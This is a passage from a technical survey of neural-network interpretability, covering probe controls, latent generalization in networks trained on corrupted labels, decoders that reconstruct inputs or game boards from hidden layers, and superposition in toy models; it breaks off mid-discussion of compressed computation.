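In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models reason step by step. They copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the answer would be correct. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average over 25 tasks was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Because activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, they always tested the probe on questions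 it had not seen.

Copies from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang had done for word types. Probes reached about 0.6 on it, so position is partly readable. A second control kept the real labels but shuffled them among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels, and the probes fell to 0.55 and 0.53. Position therefore explains little of the original result. Neither control rules out that the probe recognises easy questions, on which copies from any position may work more often. Shuffling the labels within each question would test that.

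Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looked for signs that a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The probe has to distinguish suspect questions from similar ones that the model can't have seen, but it may succeed because the two sets differ in topic or style. Braun therefore used a text-only baseline as well as the random-label control. The baseline combines averaged word embeddings, short character sequences, text length and similar features with statistics from another model that has not seen the questions.

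Braun showed in simulations that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can fail badly as a test for contamination. With no contamination, the test gave a false positive 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features, which a researcher might add to be more careful, made the baseline harder to fit, so its accuracy dropped from 65% to 57% and the difference between the two accuracies grew.

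Braun avoided this by testing how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out any baseline that is the same for every layer. But differences in style can also become easier or harder to decode with depth. To correct for this, Braun split the unseen questions into two groups that differed in style and measured how well a probe could separate them at each layer. On real models, this correction varied more from one split to another than the test result varied under random labels. When Braun included that variation, the p-value of the only result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

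## Networks trained on wrong labels: accurate probes on inaccurate models

Hewitt and Liang trained a probe on random labels without changing the network. Researchers can also train the network itself on random labels, and a large network will learn them almost perfectly. Alain and Bengio chose not to probe such networks because they expected the probes to overfit. Ketha and Ramaswamy did probe them, and followed up those experiments in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026). Their probes often classified new images far more accurately than the networks did. They call this "latent generalization", an ability the network retains internally but doesn't show in its output.

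The researchers replaced each training image's label, with probability c, by one drawn at random from all the classes, including the original. They varied this degree of corruption, c, from 0 to 100% and always tested on correct labels. The networks included MLPs, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, and the data included MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MLPs had hidden layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 ReLU units. Trained with stochastic gradient descent, the MLPs learned more than 99.9% of their training labels at every degree of corruption.

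### A probe that compares angles

The probe, called the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), builds a subspace through the origin for each class. It takes the activations of all training images with that class's label, right or wrong, and adds a negative copy of each activation vector to centre the data on the origin. It then finds the principal components of these data and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The components it keeps span the subspace.

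To classify a new image, the probe projects the image's activations h onto each subspace, which gives the point in that subspace closest to h. It then measures the angle between h and each projection and predicts the class with the smallest angle. The probe uses only the corrupted labels that the network was trained on, not the true labels.

The table gives test accuracy for the MLPs in the earlier experiments. The probe's score is for whichever layer did best.

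| Corruption | Training labels that are correct | MNIST, model | MNIST, probe | CIFAR-10, model | CIFAR-10, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 87.4% | 96.9% | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| 40% | 64% | 73.3% | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.2% |
| 60% | 46% | 54.2% | 94.8% | 30.6% | 44.9% |
| 80% | 28% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 19.7% | 32.4% |

Models trained on uncorrupted labels scored 97.9% on MNIST and 56.4% on CIFAR-10. At 60% corruption, the probe therefore recovered almost all the accuracy the MNIST model had lost. In most of the MLPs, probe accuracy dropped from the raw image to the first hidden layer, which has only 128 units, and rose again in the later layers. Probes on the widest layers tended to be the most accurate.

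The gains were similar in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, where the probe scored 94% and the model 47% at 60% corruption. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gains never exceeded three percentage points. In ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, the probe did slightly worse than the model.

### The probe can average out the wrong labels

With ten equally common classes and 60% corruption, an image keeps its true label 40% of the time and otherwise gets a random one, which is correct one time in ten. So 46% of the images labelled k belong to class k, and 6% come from each of the other nine classes. More than half of the labels are wrong, but class k still outnumbers any other class among these images by almost eight to one.

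A probe that averages over each label can exploit this. Let mₖ be the average activations of images that truly belong to class k, and m the average over all images. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the activations, the average for the images labelled k is

(1 − c)·mₖ + c·m

Suppose the probe scores each class by taking the dot product of this average and the new image's activations h. The second term adds c·(h·m) to every class's score, so it can't change which class scores highest. The first term shrinks all the differences between classes by the same factor. With enough data, the probe therefore makes the same predictions as it would with correct labels, unless c is 100% and the first term is zero.

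Each average also contains sampling error. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so the error is small, but at 80% corruption the differences between classes shrink to a fifth of their original size, making the error five times as large relative to them. Tiny ImageNet has 500 images per class, which may help explain the small gains there.

The calculation works for any fixed set of numbers computed from the image, including its pixels, so it doesn't require a trained network. It is only approximate for MASC, which compares subspaces rather than averages. But the two researchers also tried a probe that picks the class whose average is at the smallest angle to the image's vector, and this probe beat MASC in most layers of the convolutional networks.

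The models' test accuracies fit this explanation. On MNIST, a method that copied the label of the most similar training image would have a test accuracy roughly equal to the share of training labels that were correct, and the MLP's accuracy was only 4 to 9 percentage points above that share. A probe that averages thousands of labels can be much more accurate than a network that has memorised them individually, even if the network has no hidden ability to generalise.

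Another of the earlier experiments supports this explanation. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted MASC with corrupted labels on networks trained with correct ones. The probe's test accuracy was often close to the network's or higher. Since the networks were trained without wrong labels, the probe itself must have been robust to the noise.

### Accuracy before training

If the probe can remove the noise by itself, it should also work on an untrained network. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this at epoch 0, before the first weight update. The models' accuracy was at chance, but MASC's was well above it. In the earlier experiments, the probe on random weights beat the fully trained model, except when 20% or less of the labels were corrupted.

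When label corruption was high, MASC on random weights scored higher in the first two probed layers of ResNet-18, which have 16,384 activations each, than the model's best test accuracy at any point in training. In the first of these layers, MASC's score hardly changed during training, so training on the labels had not produced what the probe was reading there.

At the best layer, the probe usually scored higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. For MASC, the exceptions were AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80% corruption, and both MLPs at 80%. On MNIST at 80% corruption, MASC reached 83.4% on the trained MLP, compared with 32.1% for the model itself, but it scored even higher on the untrained MLP.

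The comparison with raw inputs also suggests that training accounts for some of the probe's accuracy. At 40% label corruption, MASC reached about 95% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10 when applied to MLPs trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Both scores were higher than its accuracy on the raw pixels.

The researchers also fitted MASC with the true labels. Even on an MNIST network trained with 100% corruption, the probe reached 95% accuracy in the last hidden layer. All of the probe's information about the classes came from the true labels, so the result shows only that the network had not destroyed the differences between digits. Linear probes on Alain and Bengio's untrained convolutional network did better, with errors of 2%.

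### How the gap opens during training

To investigate where the hidden accuracy comes from, Ketha and Ramaswamy refitted the probe at many points during training. In most networks, the model's and the probe's accuracy rose together over the first few epochs. After a peak, the model's accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's fell less in the best layers and then levelled off.

The model's early peak was already known. Krueger, Bengio and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. The probe's rise is better evidence that training helps. The share of correct labels is the same at every epoch, so averaging can't explain an improvement from one epoch to the next. The activations must have become easier to classify, and later memorisation didn't fully undo this.

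Memorisation changed how the network represents its training images. In the earlier experiments, the researchers used the probe to relabel the training set. At 60% corruption, the probe on the MNIST MLP classified about 95% of test images correctly, but it assigned the true class to only 20% of the mislabelled training images. On the convolutional network, the probe corrected 88% of the mislabelled images.

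One possible reason is that the MLP had moved the mislabelled images towards their wrong classes. Another is that the probe had memorised them, since it built each subspace from those same images. On the MNIST MLP trained on correct labels, a probe fitted with 60% corruption matched the corrupted labels slightly less often than the network's own predictions did. The probe therefore showed no sign of memorisation, which suggests the first explanation. But in an MLP trained with Adam, MASC fitted more than 90% of completely random labels from a layer of 2,048 units, so the probe can memorise too.

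### A quadratic probe and a linear one

MASC looks like a simple geometric rule, but Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that it is not linear. If p₁, p₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors that span a class's subspace, the smallest angle belongs to the class with the largest value of

(h·p₁)² + (h·p₂)² + …

The squares make the score quadratic in the activations, so the probe can compute some functions that a linear probe can't, such as exclusive or (XOR). With 0 written as −1, the two inputs whose XOR is 1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on one line through the origin. The other two inputs lie on the line at right angles to it. MASC finds these two lines and classifies all four inputs correctly from the raw bits.

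VeLPIC is a linear probe built to check how much the squares mattered. It keeps only the first principal component for each class. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so VeLPIC flips it if necessary to agree with the average of the training activations. The result is one unit vector vₖ per class, and the probe predicts the class with the largest vₖ·h.

The linear probe often beat MASC, especially at high corruption, so much of the hidden accuracy doesn't depend on a quadratic readout. MASC was clearly better in the early layers of ResNet-18 and better in some later layers of the MLPs. At the best layer, the linear probe scored higher with trained weights than with random weights in every case but one, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption. This is better evidence that training contributes than the MASC results, which had four exceptions.

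Linearity alone isn't enough to produce the effect. When logistic regression, the standard linear probe, was trained on the same corrupted labels, its accuracy followed the model's in at least one layer of most networks, including the decline after the peak. Later in training and at high corruption, VeLPIC was almost always more accurate than logistic regression.

Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to fit the corrupted labels. The network's own output layer is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, and it reproduces the wrong labels almost perfectly, so a logistic regression probe trained on that layer with the same labels can learn to do the same. VeLPIC summarises thousands of activations in one direction per class rather than fitting each training label, which leaves it little room to memorise the wrong ones.

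### Putting the probe into the network

In one experiment, they moved the linear probe into the model by replacing the output layer's weights with the vectors vₖ and setting its biases to zero. The output layer already multiplies the last hidden layer's activations by one list of weights per class and picks the class with the largest result, so the edited model makes the same predictions as VeLPIC on the last hidden layer, without further training.

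Making the edit late in training immediately raised test accuracy in most networks. ResNet-18 was the main exception, because probes on its later layers were no more accurate than the model itself. Accuracy on the corrupted training set settled near the share of correct labels (46% in the example above), so the edited network had largely stopped reproducing the wrong labels.

In the MNIST MLP, the edit replaces only about 0.4% of the weights and biases. It shows that the other 99.6% can support much better predictions with a different linear readout, and that the corrupted training data are enough to find that readout. Someone with a badly trained network could use the edit to repair it with little computation.

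Ketha and Ramaswamy also take the edit as evidence that the hidden accuracy isn't mainly due to the power of their original probe. This evidence is weak, because the edited model uses the new probe as its output layer and so must have the same accuracy as that probe. The edit would also work on an untrained network, raising its accuracy to whatever VeLPIC achieves on random weights. Comparing the trained and untrained networks after the edit would show how much training had added, but comparing the probe's scores on the two networks would show the same thing.

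The edit also doesn't show that the original network used the information, because it leaves the activations alone and replaces the layer that reads them. The researchers say they don't understand why ordinary training fails to find the better readout. At least part of the reason seems to be that training rewards matching the corrupted labels, and the better readout matches fewer than half of them at 60% corruption.

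The results of further training fit this. The researchers edited networks after 40 epochs, then trained them on the corrupted data for another 60. Test accuracy often fell again, though usually not as far as without the edit. The CIFAR-10 MLP at 80% corruption ended up worse than the unedited network. These results come from a single run of each network.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a probe

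*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a different repair, which resets the last few layers to their weights from an earlier epoch. The paper reports that memorisation happens mainly in the deeper layers, so this reset should restore generalisation. The restored weights come from the network's own training, so a success can't be due to a newly fitted probe. Gupta et al. (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, joined early layers from one network to deeper layers from another. When the early layers came from a network trained on noisy labels and the deeper layers from one trained on clean labels, the combined network could not memorise perfectly.

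*Reason to Rote* (2025) studied transformers, which Ketha and Ramaswamy did not, on tasks such as four-digit addition with some wrong answers in the training data. Linear probes could read correct intermediate results even when the model gave a memorised wrong answer. Disrupting the computation of those results also impaired the model's recall of the wrong answers. In the addition task, the activation patterns of neurons in the higher layers had shifted slightly to fit the wrong answers. The model was therefore using the correct computation to produce its memorised mistakes, not just encoding the results in a form that a probe could read.

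## Reconstructing inputs and game positions from hidden layers

Researchers who use probes have to decide in advance what to look for, such as a carry, a part of speech or a class. They don't have to do this with a decoder that rebuilds the whole input from a hidden layer. If the decoder reproduces the outline of a shirt but not its stripes, the layer has probably kept the outline and lost the stripes. However, part of every reconstruction comes from the decoder rather than the hidden layer.

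Most of these decoders minimise the squared error between the reconstruction and the original. Given the activations h, the lowest expected error comes from the average of all the inputs x that could have produced them:

x̂ = E[x | h]

An ideal decoder reproduces the input exactly if only one input produces the given activations. If several do, it outputs their average, weighted by how common each one was in the training data. The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the best decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both, which isn't a possible input. It reconstructs the other two inputs perfectly, and its R² over all four is 0.5.

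A blend of very different candidate images looks blurry, so the viewer can tell that information is missing, but a blend of similar ones looks like a typical example, and the viewer can't tell which details came from the activations. Some decoders also add details that weren't in the original. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), decoders restored handwritten digits from low-resolution copies. Those trained on noisy copies sometimes added false details, and more noise made this worse, yet all their reconstructions were consistent with the low-resolution input.

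### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) proposed a way to separate the decoder's limitations from the network's. Their method, ClaDec, freezes an image classifier and trains a decoder to rebuild the image from one layer's activations. For comparison, they train an autoencoder with the same architecture as the classifier and decoder combined, but with both halves trained to reconstruct the image. If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the architecture may be responsible, but if it is missing only from ClaDec's, they attribute the loss to the classifier.

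They explain the idea with a linear network that has two inputs and one hidden unit. Suppose, for example, that the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and have variances of 4 and 1, and that only x₂ matters for the task. The best autoencoder keeps x₁, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. The task network keeps x₂, so a decoder can rebuild x₂ exactly but has to replace x₁ with its average, and its reconstruction accounts for only 20% of the variance. This reconstruction is much worse overall than the autoencoder's, but better for x₂.

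Schneider and Vlachos tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They also trained new classifiers on the reconstructions, reasoning that images that faithfully reflect a good classifier's activations should help with the same task.

| Decoded layer | Error, ClaDec | Error, autoencoder | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, autoencoder |
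|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 | 89% | 83% |

ClaDec's images were less like the originals than the autoencoder's were, but easier to classify. Schneider and Vlachos (2022) reported in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* that this advantage often disappeared at the last layer of larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, new classifiers reached 39% accuracy on ClaDec's last-layer images and 51% on the autoencoder's.

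The reconstructions can show roughly where a mistake arises. One sandal that the classifier got wrong already looked like a sneaker when decoded from the third-from-last layer, with the gaps between its straps filled in. The autoencoder's version still looked like a sandal. But the decoder's training images influence what replaces a lost detail. When Schneider and Vlachos gave the decoder only 2% of the units in one layer, some reconstructions were faint overlays of sneakers and trousers, as the averaging formula predicts.

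A misclassified CIFAR-100 photograph of a Black girl is a more troubling case. The image decoded from one layer showed her with a more common hairstyle, and the image decoded from the last layer showed a white woman. The change from girl to woman may reflect the classifier's mistake. Her skin colour probably changed because the activations no longer determined it well and lighter skin was more common in the training images, so the picture is weak evidence that the classifier represented her as white.

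In the 2022 experiments, Schneider and Vlachos also decoded an untrained network. The reconstruction error was 5.4 with random weights, 6.6 after four epochs of training and 6.1 after 64, compared with 3.3 for the autoencoder. Training therefore made the network discard more of the image but made the class easier to recover. New classifiers reached 89.5% accuracy on images decoded from the trained network and 85% on those from the untrained one.

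### Trading legibility for fidelity

Schneider and Vlachos suspected that their images reflected the training data more than the classifier. They added a second term to the decoder's loss:

(1 − α)·(reconstruction error) + α·(classification loss)

The second term compares the true label with the classifier's prediction when the decoded image is fed back into it. At α = 0, the decoder is trained only to match the original. As α rises, it increasingly produces images that the classifier can easily label.

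They measure legibility by similarity to the original, and fidelity by the accuracy of a newly trained classifier. At α = 0.9, the reconstruction error rose only from 7.5 to 8.4, while accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1%. Handbags kept a recognisable shape, but their handles became more alike. At α = 1, accuracy was 90.3%, but the error was 285.5 and people could no longer recognise the objects.

Both measures have weaknesses. A decoder that fills gaps with typical details can produce a legible image that reveals little about the layer. The second term directly rewards images that carry the true label, so it should raise accuracy whether or not the images describe the classifier more faithfully.

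### Rebuilding one layer's input at a time

An image decoded from a deep layer reflects the information lost in that layer and in every earlier one. Spiridonov and colleagues avoided this by reconstructing patches of each layer's own input, so their decoder had to invert only one layer.

They also tried wider decoders, which add an MLP with up to 16 times as many hidden units as the layer has outputs. For each layer, they compared three encoders: the trained layer, a copy with random weights, and a copy trained jointly with the decoder to preserve the patches. The jointly trained copy did best for nearly every layer, so most layers could have preserved more of their input at the same width.

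R² fell with depth in most of the networks, but it depended more on whether a layer increased or reduced the number of channels (the numbers stored at each position in the image). ResNet50 alternates between the two kinds of layer. R² was close to 1 at every depth in the layers that increased the number of channels, but started at 0.84 and declined in the layers that reduced it.

A limit on linear decoders explains much of this pattern. If a layer turns each patch into n numbers, a linear decoder's R² cannot exceed the share of the patches' variance in their n leading principal components. Reverse R² has the same kind of ceiling. The limit therefore depends on how many directions the patches vary in, which may be far fewer than the number of values in each patch.

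Spiridonov and colleagues define a layer's effective compression as the number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance in its inputs, divided by n, the number of outputs. If it is below 1, the layer has enough outputs to preserve almost all of its input, and R² was close to 1 in such layers. The table shows four layers of ResNet50 that each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128, a nominal compression of 9.

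| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Depth and nominal compression don't explain the jump at the second layer, but its patches vary in only about half as many directions. The rank correlation between R² and effective compression ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. The rank correlation between R² and depth was −0.97 in VGG16, which repeats one type of layer, but only −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, which mix several types.

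The training task also affects R², because it changes what reaches the deep layers. In the last layer of ResNet18, R² was 0.93 after training on ten classes of photographs and 0.49 after training on 100. Layers with random weights, given the same patches, showed almost the same average difference between the two tasks, so the difference came from the patches. Activations that only have to separate ten classes probably vary in fewer directions.

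On average, trained layers preserved less of their input than random ones in 10 of 13 networks. The difference ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in ResNet18 trained on ten classes. Spiridonov and colleagues then copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random layers. Copying the directions of the weights (their singular vectors) usually raised R². Copying their relative strengths lowered it, as did making each unit active as often as in the trained network. Larger opposing effects can therefore produce a small overall difference.

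Decoder size rarely changed whether the trained or random layers scored higher. Their order was the same with the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 comparisons. But the decoders failed both quality checks that the researchers had set in advance. Scores were supposed to stop improving as the decoders grew, but they did not. Scores were also supposed to be low on shuffled data, where the activations and patches no longer match, but the widest decoders had an average R² of 0.12. This is puzzling because, without a match, a decoder should do no better than always predicting the average patch, which has an R² of 0. R² also gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary most, so it can rank layers differently from mutual information.

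### Averaging the images that activate a unit

A small MLP allows a simpler approach. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 ReLU units, on MNIST digits. To picture what a hidden unit responds to, they averaged the training images that activated it and, separately, those that didn't. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a "feature balance map", in which red areas are associated with the unit being active and blue areas with it being inactive.

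This method trains no decoder, but each average is exactly what the best squared-error decoder would output if it knew only whether that unit was active. The maps therefore have the same weakness as other reconstructions. If p is the share of images that activate the unit, and a is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, the map's value at pixel x is

E[x | a = 1] − E[x | a = 0] = Cov(a, x) / (p(1 − p))

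The covariance can be large even for a pixel that has no effect on the unit. A first-layer unit connected to a single pixel would produce a map showing whole strokes, because neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to be dark together. A unit with random weights could also produce digit-like shapes, and Yerrapati and colleagues report no baseline from an untrained network.

The weights from the 16 units to the outputs are better evidence of what the network uses, because each digit's score is a weighted sum of those units' activations. For example, the third unit strongly supports the digit 3, and the eighth counts against it. No digit's score depends on just one unit, so a picture of one unit explains only part of a decision.

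### A decoder that never sees the later boards

A decoder trained on the correct answers may learn to compute them itself, as a probe can learn to compute a carry. Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing neural network planning*, tried to avoid this by training a decoder on one hidden state and applying it to others. They wanted to know whether a network that plans ahead represents the future states it evaluates. They started with a task that involves no planning but has known intermediate states.

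The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The network received a starting board and had to output the number of live cells after two, three or four steps. An encoder turned the board into a hidden state. An LSTM, a recurrent network that applies the same weights repeatedly, updated this state, and another network counted the live cells from the updated state. The training data for this task contained the final counts but none of the boards after the starting one.

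The decoder learned to rebuild the starting board from the encoder's output. Wichers and colleagues then applied it to the hidden state after each LSTM step. If the LSTM stores later boards in the same format as the first, the decoder should rebuild them too.

At first, many decoded cells came out halfway between alive and dead. The researchers therefore added an adversarial loss, which requires a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell real boards from decoded ones. If G(h) is the board decoded from the hidden state h, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a board is real, the usual form of the decoder's extra loss is

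−log D(G(h))

The loss is small when the discriminator classifies a decoded board as real. The discriminator easily detects half-alive cells, so the decoder learns to make each cell clearly alive or dead. But the discriminator checks only whether a board looks real, so the decoder never learns which later board is correct, and its wrong boards can look as convincing as right ones.

Wichers and colleagues knew the true boards, so they could check the decoded boards against them. They left out the starting board, which they had used to train the decoder. The table gives the mean correlation between the decoded and true boards for each combination they tried, with the number of training runs in brackets.

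| Steps in the game | Two LSTM steps | Three LSTM steps | Four LSTM steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.79 (8 runs) | 0.81 (5 runs) | 0.73 (9 runs) |
| Three | 0.93 (7 runs) | 0.76 (8 runs) | 0.76 (4 runs) |
| Four | – | 0.86 (3 runs) | – |

A decoder that repeated the starting board would do much worse, at least on random boards. If half the cells start alive at random, a live cell is alive one step later 33% of the time and a dead cell 22% of the time, so the correlation between the two boards is 0.12. The decoder also could not have learned the rules of the game from its own training, because it never had to produce a particular later board. The LSTM must therefore have done at least part of the computation.

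### How the setup favoured success

The training favored a single format across all the hidden states. The counting network was also trained to count the live cells on the starting board directly from the encoder's output, so the first and last hidden states had to work with the same counting network. The LSTM reused the same weights at each step, which made it more likely that the hidden states in between shared that format.

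The researchers measured how much such choices matter in a companion paper, *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024). The network had to output the whole final board, so they trained the decoder on both the first and last boards, and only the boards in between tested the method. They counted a decoded board as a match if at least 95% of its cells agreed with a true intermediate board. With three steps, the average score was 0.99 out of 1. It fell to 0.56 when they didn't train the encoder and decoder to reproduce the starting board, and to 0.40 when each step had its own weights.

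The adversarial loss raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71 when the network had only two steps to compute three steps of the game. It made no difference when the network was not trained on the starting board.

The researchers also selected results in ways that favoured the method. They kept only networks that predicted the final board with 99% accuracy, and reported the better of two scores for each network, with and without the adversarial loss. Choosing the better score requires the true intermediate boards, which nobody would have when looking for an unknown plan.

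One result does suggest that the network used the intermediate boards. In 15 training runs with three steps, the second and third boards became readable about 5,500 and 2,800 updates before the final one. Wichers and colleagues think the network learned the earlier boards first because it needed them to compute the last. A test would be to change an intermediate state and check whether the final board changes to match.

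### The failure on chess

Wichers and colleagues then studied an existing AlphaZero-style chess network without changing its weights. They trained a decoder to output the current position from the first layer and the position after the network's chosen move from the last layer before its outputs. They applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions the network evaluated while choosing its move.

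Most decoded boards resembled the current position with pieces added or removed at random. In one, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers produced legal queen moves, but not consistently, and the adversarial loss didn't noticeably help.

The network may not have been searching through future positions, or it may have represented them in a form that the decoder couldn't read. Wichers and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a plan such as attacking on the king's side doesn't require the exact position of every piece. Their Game of Life results also make a failure of the method plausible. In that simpler task, removing input reconstruction from the network's training was enough to nearly halve the score, and the chess network was also trained without it.

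Decoding future boards works better when the network is trained for it. MuZero, a game-playing system, plans with a network that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a move. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that learned to reproduce the true boards. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. Training to reduce the decoder's errors also changed MuZero's hidden states, so the result doesn't show that MuZero trained without a decoder stores boards in such a readable form.

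The evidence of looking ahead is better for another chess network, Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for individual future moves rather than whole boards. They chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. A probe used Leela's activations before the current move to predict the player's following move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. On a copy of Leela with random weights, accuracy was 15%.

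Leela has separate activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues also took activations from a slightly altered position and used them to replace those for the square where the later move would end. In one layer, this reduced the odds of the correct current move by an average factor of 6.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy there was low.

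The Leela results show that a chess network can encode a future move without encoding the whole board in a readable form, which supports the second explanation. They can't establish why the decoder failed on the first network, because Leela is a different network.

Researchers can also read moves from hidden layers without training a new decoder. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's intermediate activations into its output layers, which turn activations into moves. The moves became stronger with depth, but in 8,648 puzzles an intermediate layer gave the correct move and the final output didn't. Leela often replaced a sacrifice with a quieter move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

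## More features than neurons: reading out a compressed layer

A linear decoder can recover at most as many independent quantities from a layer as the layer has units. But a network can represent more features than that by giving them overlapping directions, provided each feature is absent most of the time and a nonlinear function reads it out. Researchers call this superposition. It complicates probing because a probe aimed at one feature also picks up parts of the others.

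### Three features in two units

Take a layer with two units and no activation function, so that its activations can be negative. Three features, each either 0 or 1, share the layer, and each has its own direction, 120° from the other two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read feature 1, a probe takes the dot product of the activations with w₁.

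| Active features | Reading for feature 1 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only, or 3 only | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 is interference from a feature other than the one the probe measures, and a ReLU removes it. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the interference halves the reading, and a ReLU can't correct that. If all three features are active, their directions cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are active.

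How much this matters depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. A linear probe that classifies the feature as active when the reading is above 0.25 is wrong only when all three are active, which happens with probability p³. A linear probe that predicts the feature's value does worse. If each feature has variance v, the reading has variance v + v/4 + v/4, or 1.5v, of which only v comes from feature 1. The best R² is therefore 1/1.5, or 0.67, whatever p is. With a ReLU on the reading, R² is 1 − p/2 − p²/(1 − p).

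| How often each feature is active | Accuracy of yes-or-no probe | R², linear probe | R², with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9999% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Rare features interfere less often, but feature 1 is also active less often, so the linear R² never improves. An R² of 0.67 can therefore come from a feature that the next layer can recover almost perfectly with its ReLU. The accuracies also need a baseline, because a probe that always outputs "no" is right 99% of the time in the first row.

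If the layer stored only features 1 and 2, one in each unit, the linear R² would be 1 for both and 0 for feature 3. The average would also be 0.67, so superposition doesn't improve a linear readout. It helps only if features are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their network compresses a list of features x into a smaller layer and rebuilds it:

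h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the network uses the same directions to write and read the features. A negative bias removes small amounts of interference. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted some features more than others.

With 20 features and five hidden units, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were common. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it stored two features along the same direction, one on the positive side and one on the negative. When features were rarer still, it used more complicated arrangements.

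Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, or hidden unit. That would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. They also said it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. The toy network's task was to compress 20 features into five units, which left little alternative to sharing units among features.

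### Compressed computation

Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. In 2025, researchers built a toy model called Compressed Computation, which seemed to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. It received 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and had to compute the ReLU of each with 50 ReLU neurons.

A simple solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An ignored input has an expected squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reduced this average to about 0.06 and treated all the inputs alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

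*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network also had a residual connection, which passed the inputs through a fixed set of random directions and back. These directions weren't quite at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. In effect, the network had to match

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

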